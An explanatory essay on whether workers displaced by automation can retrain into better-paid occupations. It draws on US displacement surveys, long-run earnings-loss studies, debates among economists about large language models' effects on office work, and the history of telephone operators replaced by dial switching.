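# Can displaced manual and clerical workers retrain into better-paid work, before and after large language models?

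## What displaced workers lose, and what moving up would mean

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the employer closed, moved, cut the position or had too little work. Displacement happens in good years and bad, and automation is one of many causes. Robots took over jobs on assembly lines, and computers took over much of the typing, filing and bookkeeping that offices once did by hand. People who held those jobs are often told that they can retrain, by learning the skills of a different occupation in a classroom, on the job or in an apprenticeship, and end up better paid. Economists were already debating how often that happens when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and brought large language models (LLMs) into wide use. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that can write, summarise, program and answer questions. Much of the better-paid office work that people used to retrain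 into consists of these tasks, so the debate now also covers whether those jobs are still available to people who retrain.

People often say that workers have "recovered" from a layoff without distinguishing between finding any job, regaining the old wage, and exceeding it. Suppose a bookkeeper loses a job paying $45,000 a year. If she takes a shop job at $32,000, she counts as a success in placement statistics. If she instead earns $55,000 as a bookkeeper at a richer firm, she has exceeded her old wage without changing occupation. Trading up means moving after displacement into an occupation that pays more than the lost job did. Taking the shop job is occupational downgrading, a move into an occupation that needs fewer skills and pays less.

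### The 2026 survey of displaced workers

Every second January since 1984, the US government has added questions about lost jobs to its monthly household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), released on 27 August, covers jobs lost from January 2023 through December 2025 and records people's work situation in January 2026. Over those three years, 7.4 million people lost jobs, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey period. Of the 7.4 million, 3.3 million had worked for their employer for at least three years. The Bureau calls these workers long-tenured and reports on them in the most detail.

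Two-thirds of the long-tenured group (66.1%) were working again in January 2026. Another 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% had left the labour force. The share back in work fell with age, from 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 to 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and over. It differed little by occupation. The rate was 69.2% for people from sales and office jobs and 65.3% for both production, transport and material moving workers and managers and professionals. Gaps this small deserve little weight given the sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes even the production and transport group's eight-point fall, from 73.7% two years earlier, as little change. The Bureau's *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024) breaks the earlier figures down further and shows nearly equal rates for office and administrative workers (68.4%) and production workers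 (68.8%).

The share back in work barely changed between the two surveys, but pay moved quite differently. Among people who had lost a full-time job, held another one and reported their old earnings, only about 49% were earning at least as much as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 62% in *Worker Displacement* (2024) and at 55% in January 2008, at the start of the Great Recession.

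The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs* (2026) gives head counts in four pay bands. Turned into shares of those who reported their old earnings, they look like this:

| New full-time pay compared with the lost job | All industries | Lost a manufacturing job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower by 20% or more | 27% | 33% |
| Lower by less than 20% | 24% | 24% |
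| Equal, or higher by less than 20% | 26% | 26% |
| Higher by 20% or more | 23% | 17% |

The bottom row comes closest to counting people who moved into better-paid work, but it does not separate those who changed occupation from those who did not. It also covers only people who had found full-time work. The 302,000 people in that row are about 9% of all 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers. The true share could be higher, because roughly 250,000 of the full-time workers did not give their old earnings, and some of the 152,000 who had gone to work for themselves or their families may have done well. It could also be lower after inflation, for which the release mentions no adjustment. If there was none, a worker on the same dollar wage in January 2026 as in early 2023 had in effect taken a pay cut.

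The survey also cannot separate job losses caused by automation from other job losses. Interviewers ask whether a plant closed or moved, whether there was too little work, or whether the employer abolished the position or shift, but not why the position was abolished. The share of long-tenured displacements due to abolished positions rose from 37.5% to 44.4%, a pattern that either software replacing staff or ordinary corporate reorganisation would produce.

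### The wage they would have had

Even a worker who regains the old wage has usually fallen behind, because the pay of people who keep their jobs tends to grow. The founding study of this loss is Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993). They defined the loss as the difference between what displaced workers earned and what they would have earned without the events that led to their job loss. They estimated it from the quarterly pay records that employers file for tax purposes, using data on 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 through 1986. They compared workers who stayed with a single employer throughout with 6,435 people who had spent at least six years at one firm and left it between 1980 and 1986, when it had shrunk by 30% or more.

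The people who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 show how the arithmetic works. In 1987 dollars, they had averaged $21,868 a year over 1974 to 1979, and in 1986 they earned $19,759. Judged by their own past they were down $2,108, about a tenth. Over the same years the workers who kept their jobs went from $24,672 to $27,767, a gain of $3,095. If the displaced workers would have gained as much, their yearly loss was

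−$2,108 − $3,095 = −$5,203,

which is well over twice what the before-and-after comparison suggests. Someone who had got back to exactly the old wage by 1986 would pass for recovered and still be $3,095 a year short. The method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the pay gap between the two groups would otherwise have stayed the same. That is plausible here, since the gap had been fairly constant for years until shortly before the layoffs.

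In the fifth year after losing their jobs, workers across the whole sample earned less than they otherwise would have, by about 25% of their 1979 pay. Earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. Time without work accounted for at most a quarter of the cumulative loss, and lower pay in new jobs accounted for the rest. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job lost 17% to 19%, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%. The 38% loss counts against expecting gains from a change of sector, although it may partly reflect people who left because they had no better option.

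The 25% loss may not apply to displaced workers in general. Long-serving workers like these made up about 18% of US displacements at the time, and many came from declining heavy industry. Five years on, the loss was 40% for people from primary metals and 3.5% for people from finance, insurance and real estate. It was 34% for workers who lost jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the labour market there was very weak, and 19% for those who lost jobs in Philadelphia in 1985, when the market there was strong. *Why do earnings fall with job displacement*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cites three studies from 2012 and 2013 that question whether job loss itself causes large and lasting losses.

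The estimate is probably too low. About a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their firms never appeared in the state's pay records again, and Jacobson and his co-authors dropped them because some had only moved away or become self-employed. Including them would have added about 15 percentage points to the loss. Their exclusion also helps explain an apparent conflict over age. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, found that losses depended only slightly on age, whereas the 2026 survey shows that older people are far less likely to be back in work. But the Pennsylvania sample excluded anyone born before 1930 or without wages for a full calendar year, so it leaves out older workers who never found another job.

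How much retraining can help depends partly on why the new jobs pay less. Jacobson and his colleagues listed several possible reasons: skills that were useful only at the old firm, an unusually good match between worker and job, a wage premium won by a union or offered by the employer, and pay schemes that reward long service late in a career. Training might replace a lost skill, but it cannot restore a union premium. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (2020), by Woodbury and co-authors, found that workers displaced during the Great Recession lost earnings mainly because their hourly wages dropped and then recovered slowly, if at all. Lost employer premiums explained only 11% of the average earnings loss. The paper points instead to lost specific skills or lost good matches, so retraining might recover part of the loss.

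### Routine work and AI exposure

Economists who study automation usually sort work by task, because a machine seldom takes over a whole job. Routine tasks follow explicit rules that an engineer can program a machine to carry out. An assembler who fits the same part to the same housing several hundred times a shift does routine manual work. An accounts clerk who matches invoices to orders, enters the amounts and files the papers does routine cognitive work. These two kinds of work differ in surroundings and status, but both were among the first that robots and computers could do.

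Non-routine tasks call for judgement or adjustment that nobody had managed to reduce to rules. A plumber tracing a leak in an old house does non-routine manual work, and an accountant advising a client on whether to buy a competitor does non-routine cognitive work. The traditional hope was that an accounts clerk would move from routine to non-routine office work.

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of scoring it. The older one dates from 2017, before LLMs were in general use. Human raters answered 23 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how suitable each work activity was for machine learning. The newer one is based on whether an LLM would cut the time a task takes by at least half. A task counts fully if the LLM alone would do that, and counts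 half if extra software built on top of the LLM would be needed. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three count fully and four count half, its exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5. On this measure, LLMs can handle an estimated 30% to 34% of tasks on average.

Hyman and colleagues also compared both scores with the older classification of jobs by how routine they are. The 2017 score correlates with routine cognitive work, while the LLM score correlates with both routine and non-routine cognitive work, so it covers accountants as well as clerks.

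Hyman and colleagues describe exposure as potential rather than realised substitution, so a high score does not forecast layoffs. If a task takes half the time, an employer may cut staff, take on twice the work, or use the saved hours for something else, and demand for the service may be growing anyway. Employment trends differed among 18 occupations that analysts were watching for effects of AI, according to figures to May 2025 reported in the Daily Herald. Employment of customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in a year, while employment of medical secretaries and assistants grew quickly because health care was booming. Total employment in the other 17 occupations, excluding medical secretaries and assistants, fell by 1.6%.

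### Pay that rises without help from the training

The return to training is the difference between what trainees earn and what similar people who did not train earn. The main difficulty in measuring it is finding similar people. People choose whether to train, or a caseworker steers them, and those who enrol differ from those who do not. Economists call this problem selection.

The timing of enrolment can make training look more effective than it is. People tend to sign up just after their pay has dropped, and pay that has dropped for a temporary reason tends to recover. This pattern is called the Ashenfelter dip, after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, whose work on training programmes dates from the 1970s. In an invented example, a hundred clerks normally earn $10,000 a quarter. Their employer runs short of work and cuts their hours, their pay falls to $6,000, and then they lose their jobs.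 Fifty of them take a course that teaches them nothing useful. A year later those fifty have found work at $9,000 a quarter, and the college advertises that its graduates raised their earnings by half. But the fifty who skipped the course also went from $6,000 to $9,000. The course added nothing to earnings, and all hundred clerks still earn $1,000 a quarter less than they did before their hours were cut.

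Real displaced workers show such a dip. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, an earlier version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) found that pay began to fall about three years before the job ended, partly because of temporary layoffs. By the last quarter before separation, it was about $1,000 below its expected level. If they had known only the final year's pay, they would have estimated a long-term loss little more than half as large. Using that year as the baseline understates the loss from displacement and overstates the gain from a training course.

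Comparing trainees with non-trainees solves the problem only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Suppose the fifty clerks who enrolled were more determined and would have found jobs at $9,500 a quarter with or without the course, while the rest could find only $8,500. The course would then appear to raise earnings by $1,000 a quarter even though it had no effect. The comparison can also understate a course's benefit, if the most employable clerks find new jobs quickly and only those with poor prospects train.

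Random assignment is the most reliable remedy, since a lottery for places makes trainees and the comparison group about equal in determination and prospects. Where there was no lottery, researchers match trainees with similar people. Hyman and colleagues studied people in the main US public training programme (WIOA, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014) and its predecessor. They paired each trainee with someone from a similarly exposed occupation who had received only job-search help in the same year. This method accounts fairly well for the dip, because both people can have had the same fall in pay, but less well for determination, which earnings records don't measure.

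## Four views on whether workers can move up

Few people in the debate over retraining deny that losing a job is expensive, but they disagree about whether training has moved many displaced workers into better-paid occupations, and about what LLMs are doing to the occupations that people trained for. There are two views on each question, four in all, and most people hold one on each. Optimists and sceptics about past retraining can take either side on LLMs.

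### Automation creates better work, and training leads to it

Optimists expect displaced workers who retrain to move into better-paid work. They argue that when machines make something more cheaply, people have money left over for other things, some of which take human work to provide. Much of this new work calls for judgement or technical knowledge, so it pays better than the routine jobs that disappeared. In this view, displaced workers lack only the skills for it, and training supplies them.

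Historical evidence supports the premise about demand. The MIT economist David Autor notes in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that farming employed about 35% of US workers in 1900 and around 1% in 2022, while health care, finance and software grew from very little into large employers. New technology also created occupations, such as electrician. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

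Earlier alarms about automation also proved wrong. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to carry US workers through the coming wave. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) write that the wave never came, and that a substantially larger share of the population has a job now than in 1964. The investment bank Goldman Sachs relied on the same history in 2025, when it said that predictions that technology will reduce the need for labour have "a long history but a poor track record" (quoted in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*).

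Autor argues that employers pay more for expertise that is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent collisions. But controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, nearly four times the guards' $33,380, because their job takes years of education and apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. New technology often creates jobs that, like air traffic control, require scarce expertise.

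The idea that displaced workers can move into new jobs comes mainly from policy makers. In 1962 President Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which set up the first large federal training programme. The programme was for people who could not get work because they lacked the skills that "our constantly changing economy" required, a phrase Jacobs quotes in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (2025). It took in 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972. Men typically trained as machine-shop workers, car mechanics and welders, and women for clerical and administrative jobs.

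Later politicians put more weight on college. Susskind (2026) collects several of their statements in *Education*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Bill Clinton wanted two years of college to become as universal as high school, and Barack Obama said in 2010 that a high school diploma would not be enough in the coming decades. Joe Biden told a rally in 2019 that anyone who could go down a mine could learn to program. Retraining remains popular with people who write AI policy. ARI's *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (2025) calls existing US training and retraining policy critical for handling the changes ahead. Brookings, the Washington think tank, lists a "right to retraining" among emerging US state policies.

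The economist Susskind gives the most careful version of the optimistic argument. He distinguishes an economy with too few jobs from one with jobs that people cannot move into, often because they lack the skills. He thinks rich countries mainly face the second problem for now, and that more education is still the best response to it.

The optimistic case assumes that the people who lose the old jobs can get the new ones, and this is its weak point. The 60% figure covers 78 years, long enough for the entire workforce of 1940 to retire, so young people could have filled nearly all of the new professions. Autor, who argues more than most that new work keeps appearing, doubts that the workers whose expertise AI displaces will be the ones whose expertise becomes newly valuable. He also cites evidence that automation has recently been outpacing the creation of new work.

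A model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offers a compact way to state what optimists need. They write η for the fraction of displaced workers' lost wages that new jobs, government transfers or other income replace. A bookkeeper who goes from $45,000 to a $32,000 shop job has an η of 0.71. If she retrained into an occupation that paid her $55,000, it would be 1.22. Each displaced worker in the model cuts spending on an industry's products by

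λ(1 − η)w,

where w is the old wage and λ is the share of income that workers spend on those products. With η above 1 the expression turns negative, because people who had traded up would spend more than before. The baseline model does not allow for that. It limits η to between 0 and 1, and a worked example sets it at 0.3. For a rough historical value, the Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had an η of about 0.79 in 1986, measured against what they would otherwise have earned.

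### Retraining has seldom carried displaced workers up

Julian Jacobs, whose history of the 1962 act appears above, is a policy researcher at Google DeepMind and a doctoral student at Oxford. He starts from evaluations of US public programmes, which have mostly found little or no gain from the training itself. He then gives three reasons to expect disappointing results in future, which would hold even if the evaluations were too pessimistic.

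Jacobs's first reason is that there may not be enough good jobs. People who want to retrain usually want more secure and desirable work, not just any job. Jacobs grants that past technologies did not raise unemployment for long, but he thinks they reduced the number of skilled, middle-wage jobs for years, leaving more skilled workers than openings. He points to workers displaced by robots who ended up in lower-paid service jobs.

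Jacobs is cautious even about sectoral programmes, which train people for one industry with its employers' help. He calls the evidence on them overwhelmingly positive, but says they may change who gets the good jobs without adding to their number. Suppose a town has 40 openings for technicians and 60 qualified applicants. A college trains another 30 people, and 20 of them get hired. An evaluation that compared those trainees with similar people who had not trained would find a large benefit, and the benefit to them would be real. But the town would still fill only 40 jobs, and 20 people who would otherwise have been hired would be looking elsewhere.

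How much this matters depends on whether employers create additional skilled jobs when the number of skilled workers grows. Autor expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, because birth rates have fallen and populations are ageing. If he is right, trained workers should find openings. But the shortage could be concentrated in low-paid care and service jobs, which would do little to help workers move into better-paid ones.

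Jacobs's second reason is that many displaced workers cannot afford to train, or do not want to. Trainees give up pay while they study, and some also have to pay for transport and childcare. A family without savings may turn down training even if the government pays people to attend. Workers who expect to lose their jobs face an especially hard choice, since they would have to give up their current wage for one they might not get. Older workers, who are probably overrepresented in the jobs most at risk, have fewer working years left to benefit. As occupations become more specialised, less of what a person already knows carries over to the next one.

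Even people who are keen to train have trouble choosing a course. The main US programme, WIOA, gives some participants vouchers to spend with a provider of their choice. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, cites a count of about 7,000 approved providers and 75,000 courses in more than 700 occupational fields, with little comparable information on how past students did. An accounts clerk with six months of savings could use them up by choosing the wrong course.

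The third reason is that nobody can forecast demand well enough. Training organisers often tell researchers that they struggle to anticipate which jobs employers will want to fill, and workers often seem to move from one automatable occupation to another. An early example is the 1962 act, which prepared women for clerical work that computers later took over. AI exposure scores are of limited help because employers may be unable or unwilling to automate tasks that a machine could do.

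Susskind concludes that no one can identify "future-proof" skills. Programming is the best-known recent example of a failed attempt. According to Susskind, England began to require coding lessons for children in 2014, and Finland dropped long division from its national curriculum in 2016 to make room for coding. By January 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had written 90% of its own code. Susskind also cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who joked online on 1 April 2025 that a chatbot had solved a research problem for him. In May 2026 Gowers warned colleagues to sit down before reading the news that an OpenAI model had solved the planar unit distance problem, one of the best known in its field.

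These cases are strong evidence against planning a child's education around one skill, but weaker evidence against short courses. A hospital can tell a college that it needs technicians next spring, and the college can plan a six-month course without predicting what AI will do in 2035. Jacobs would reply that the jobs also have to last, because a worker who has spent her savings on retraining needs several years of good pay to earn them back, and the hospital cannot promise her that.

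Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, repeat these reasons and add that the quality of local training providers varies widely. They analysed WIOA records and found that the programme rarely moved people into less automatable work. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke, in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, quotes Molly Kinder of Brookings, who calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention". Thorbecke worries that if leaders promise reskilling and it fails, the public may blame the workers.

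Jacobs wants governments to stop assuming that training works, produce better job forecasts and try new ways of teaching. He does not conclude that they should stop paying for training. He concedes that researchers have little evidence on people displaced by automation in particular, because most participants in US public programmes have low incomes and many have never had the kind of stable job that automation could eliminate.

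### LLMs have closed the route through the office

Optimists and sceptics about past retraining agreed on where the better-paid jobs were. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, explains why so many were in offices. Production takes both physical and mental work. When machines took over much of the physical work, mental work became the scarcer of the two and rose in value. In UVA Darden's *The AI Takeoff and Future of Work*, he says economists have spent decades telling people to get more education because the economy needed people for the thinking that machines could not yet do.

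If AI systems take over mental work as well, Korinek argues, that work will no longer be scarce and the advice will lose its basis. Displaced clerks could no longer count on moving up into professional work, and professionals may need other work too. Korinek expects physical labour to gain value in that case, at least until higher wages push companies to build better robots. He does not claim to know when AI will take over mental work, or to be certain that it will. In a statement to the US Senate, Korinek (2023) warned that cognitive workers "may be next in line" after technological progress had left blue-collar workers behind over four decades.

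Before ChatGPT, Tyson and Zysman (2022) predicted in *Automation, AI & Work* that AI would replace people in routine and "increasingly nonroutine" cognitive tasks. They expected it to continue or worsen automation's harm to workers, although they also foresaw demand for people in new tasks. Transformer reports that Jerome Powell raised a similar doubt while chair of the Federal Reserve. He said that earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and created enough others, but "This may be different".

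Part of the threat to people without a degree is to the jobs that lead to better-paid work. The Financial Times' *Will AI make it harder for non-graduates to climb the jobs ladder?* (2026) describes research by Justin Heck of the non-profit Opportunity@Work and Mark Muro of Brookings on how non-graduates reach well-paid office work. Many start in low-paid jobs such as receptionist or data entry clerk. They move into what Heck and Muro call gateway occupations, such as bookkeeping clerk, administrative assistant and customer service agent, where they learn skills that better-paid occupations need. From there some become accountants, paralegals or managers in health care and education.

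More than 23 million US workers without degrees moved through these gateway jobs into higher-paid work over the past decade. That supports the optimists' account of the past, although the figure includes people who changed jobs by choice as well as displaced workers, and most of the learning happened at work. If AI takes over the gateway jobs, receptionists lose their next step up, and employers lose a supply of experienced applicants for the jobs above. Heck and Muro find that half of the pathways into higher-paid work for non-graduates are highly exposed to AI. They measure exposure by how people already use AI for work tasks, which is stronger evidence than estimates of what AI could do. But usage does not show whether employers are cutting the jobs, so the exposed pathways may narrow a great deal or hardly at all.

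Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expects knowledge workers to follow an "up or out" pattern similar to that of factory workers. When robots arrived, some highly skilled factory workers moved into supervising and maintaining them, while less skilled workers left for other industries. In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, Orrell (2025) expects some medical schedulers, insurance claims processors and financial advisers to upgrade their skills, some to take related work in another industry, and some to accept lower pay. This would hurt clerks too, because a clerk newly trained as an accountant may have to compete for openings with accountants who have lost their jobs.

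The projected fall in demand for white-collar workers is smaller than the alarmed language about it suggests. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Is Waging War on White-Collar Jobs. It Won’t End Well* (2025), a column by Adrian Wooldridge, reports on a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that covers two centuries of innovation. The paper finds that new technology has until now consistently raised demand for occupations with more education and higher pay, and projects that AI will reverse this over the next decade. Relative to mid-wage occupations, demand would fall each year by 0.59% for managers, 0.29% for professionals and 0.85% for clerical workers, or about 6%, 3% and 8% over ten years. Declines of that size would make moving up harder and more competitive, but some workers would still manage it.

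In Korinek's most pessimistic scenario, even if new occupations appear, intelligent machines could learn them too and do them more efficiently. That would leave people with "nothing to switch to", he told Transformer. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment describes an AI that is "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs". The scenario depends on AI acquiring skills faster than people can retrain, and retraining often takes a year or more. If it happened, training for work outside the office would eventually fail too, and the debate would shift to how people without paid work should get an income.

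### LLMs let people with less training do better-paid work

Autor published the first full statement of the opposite view in the magazine Noema in February 2024, as *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (Autor, 2024). *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* is the working-paper version. Like Korinek, Autor starts from the observation that AI can now do work that involves judgement, but he reaches a different conclusion about who gains from it.

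In Autor's account, computers took over routine work from clerks, bookkeepers and production workers. They also gave professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers easier access to the information they use to make decisions, which made them more productive and better paid. Many people who would once have had skilled office or factory jobs ended up in low-paid service jobs instead, and the added competition for those jobs held wages down.

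Earlier computer programs could not replace professionals because much of what professionals know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot write it down as rules. AI systems can learn some of this knowledge from examples. Autor infers that people with less training than a doctor or lawyer could use an AI system's advice and warnings to make some of the decisions that only doctors and lawyers make now. If so, some well-paid work would need fewer years of study, more people could qualify for it, and health care, legal services and education would cost less.

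Autor's main example, the nurse practitioner, has little to do with AI. In the US, nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe medicines, which only physicians used to do. Their number rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median pay was $125,900. A group of nurses and doctors began the occupation in the 1960s, during a shortage of primary care physicians. They had to create training programmes and certification, and get the rules on medical practice changed despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions, and he thinks AI could extend the range of care they provide.

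The example shows that a profession's work can pass to people with shorter training and still pay very well. It is less encouraging for a displaced clerk, who would need to become a registered nurse and then earn a master's degree. Autor acknowledges this limit, comparing AI to a video on how to replace a fuse box, which is useful to someone who has handled high-voltage wiring but dangerous to someone who has not. He writes that AI will not in general let untrained people do high-stakes work, because they will not know what to do when something unexpected happens. Gardels, in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, names nursing, design and production management as the kind of occupation Autor has in mind, and contrasts them with rote clerical work. An accounts clerk may know enough about ledgers to do part of an accountant's job with an AI system's help, but an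 assembler probably does not and would have to start with the basics.

Korinek and Autor therefore disagree about whether employers will still want a person involved once AI can exercise judgement. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that in many cases they will. A system that works alone has to be right nearly all the time, but one that advises a skilled person can make many more mistakes and still be useful. This is a good reason to keep people involved while AI is unreliable, but it weakens as AI improves. It should hold longest in work that also requires manual skill, such as fitting a catheter or repairing an aircraft.

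Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that making a job easier to enter also tends to lower the pay that made it worth entering. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in 2024 and need vocational training and federal certification. They imagine one AI tool that guides uncertified workers through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it, and another that helps certified mechanics diagnose faults. The first tool would open the occupation to almost anyone, but it would also remove the scarcity of qualified mechanics that supports their pay. Acemoglu and his co-authors classify only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers.

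A displaced worker can still gain by moving into an occupation where pay has fallen. If easier entry cut mechanics' pay to $60,000, a former assembler who used to earn $45,000 would gain $15,000, while each established mechanic would lose $19,000. If pay fell to $40,000, the assembler would gain nothing by switching. The view that LLMs help workers move into better-paid jobs therefore holds only if training requirements fall much further than pay.

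AI might also make training quicker. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* lists faster learning among AI's possible benefits for workers, and Orrell hopes AI will give people with weaker skills access to training and knowledge. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) presents a model in which this goes wrong because the skills AI is best at teaching are also those it most easily replaces at work. For the paper, 20 educators rated how much AI would improve the teaching of 194 skills. They thought it would help significantly less with skills such as perseverance and ethical reasoning. These ratings are opinions from a small convenience sample, so they justify studying the problem but cannot show how large it is.

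Autor says his thesis is a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. He says the outcome depends on how employers, governments and professions choose to use AI, and the nurse practitioners' long fight with the physicians' lobby suggests that those choices could take decades. According to the Financial Times newsletter, early evidence from software points against his thesis, with AI raising demand for the most experienced people.

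### The facts in dispute

Several of these writers combine views that seem opposed. Autor thinks computers hurt people without degrees but hopes AI could help them. Korinek accepts that economies created enough new jobs after earlier waves of automation but doubts that they will do so again. Susskind recommends more education but denies that anyone can know which skills will last. The two views of LLMs can also both be right about different occupations. For example, LLMs could stop bookkeeping clerks from moving up to accounting jobs while letting nurses take over more of doctors' work.

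The disagreements come down to six questions that evidence can help to answer:

- What happened to the people in earlier waves? Optimists need displaced factory and office workers themselves to have reached the better-paid work. It is not enough that the economy grew or that the next generation did well.
- What does it cost to change occupation? If a worker can earn back the lost pay and fees in a year or two, Jacobs's point about affordability matters little. If it takes ten years, it rules out most people over 55.
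- Does training raise pay compared with what similar people earn without it, and do some kinds of training do this much better than others?
- Are employers still hiring newcomers into better-paid office work? Korinek's argument predicts that openings will dry up, and hiring records can show this where exposure scores cannot.
- Do LLMs make better-paid work easier to enter? Autor needs employers to hire people with less training and still pay them well. Experiments in which novices work faster with an AI system do not establish that.
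- Do health care, the skilled trades and other work outside the office pay enough to count as moving up? If they do, displaced workers could still trade up even if Korinek is right about the office.

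## What happened to workers in past waves of office and factory automation

To find out whether displaced workers moved into better-paid work after earlier waves of automation, researchers have to follow the same people for years. Employment totals don't show this, because a town that loses 500 factory jobs and gains 500 office jobs has the same total even if school leavers took every office job. Economists can now track individuals through linked censuses, payroll records and social security files, in one case from as far back as 1920.

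### Telephone operators, 1920 to 1940

Early telephone operators sat at a switchboard and connected each call by plugging wires into jacks. The work required quick arithmetic, legible handwriting and patience with irritable customers, and it paid better than many alternatives. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, so about one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

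AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, then began replacing operators with mechanical switches. Turning the dial on a new telephone sent electrical pulses that moved the switches at the exchange until the line connected. AT&T expected to need up to 80% fewer operators in large cities. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the fact that cities switched to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. To see what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross looked for women who did the job in the 1920 or 1930 census and found them again ten years later. Earlier attempts to link women's census records had failed because most women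 changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had put together on a genealogy website. This gave them about 27,500 operators, whom they compared with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

A decade later, operators in cities that kept their switchboards were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators, compared with about 16 points in cities that switched to dial. The difference of roughly 9 points is the effect of automation. The effect is not larger, even though dial wiped out most of the jobs, because most operators would have left within ten years anyway, many of them to marry.

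Women who had made a career of telephone operating lost the most. Among operators over 25, automation cut the chance of still being an operator by 12 to 14 percentage points and the chance of having any job by about 7 points. Few found similar work nearby. Automation raised the chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only about one point, and the technicians who maintained the new switches were nearly all men.

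Operators who were still working after a changeover also tended to be in lower-paid occupations. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked occupations by women's typical earnings in 1940. By that measure, displaced operators' later occupations paid 5% to 6% less than those of operators in cities without dial. Displaced operators were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have fallen by at least a tenth of the ranking. The census did not collect wage data before 1940, so these figures leave out any pay cut within an occupation, and the true losses may have been larger.

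In a survey published in 1933, the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor asked 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities what they were doing a year later. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere: ten in shops, eight in clerical jobs, seven on private switchboards, four in factories, and four in other jobs such as waitress, nurse and beautician. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less than before. In all, 65% had a job, almost the same as the 66% of long-tenured displaced workers who were back in work in January 2026.

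Women who came of age after the switch to dial did better. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities before and after they switched, using data on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women with a job did not measurably change. The estimate for that share is imprecise, and the usual margin of error includes a drop as large as the loss of operator jobs.

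Among young women who worked, the share employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Women aged 21 to 25 were more likely to get the secretarial jobs, which paid about the same as operating a switchboard. Those aged 16 to 20 more often waited tables, and their occupations paid about 2% less on average than they would have without the changeover.

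So even the next generation mostly avoided losses but did not move up. This matters because the telephone exchange is about as favourable an example as optimists could find. Office work was expanding, and employers found new work for the kind of women who had once run switchboards. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before, and new job titles such as medical stenographer appeared. But in the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the changeover.

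### Typists, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks

The office jobs that took in would-be operators were part of a long expansion of white-collar work. In 1900 about 20% of American women who worked outside farming had white-collar jobs, and by 1950 nearly half did. Much of that work was routine, and routine jobs in offices and factories together later fell from about 43% of US employment in 1970 to about 26% in 2017. Deming (2015) finds that since 1980 jobs that require a lot of social skill have grown faster than others at every level of pay.

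Economists know less about what happened to typists than to telephone operators, because word processors spread gradually and no changeover date separates the typists who faced them from those who did not. A secretary whose typing disappeared might also keep her title and spend the day arranging meetings. Much of the decline in routine work happened without anyone losing a job, because fewer people entered it, with the steepest drop among the young. An office could shrink its typing pool by not replacing typists who left.

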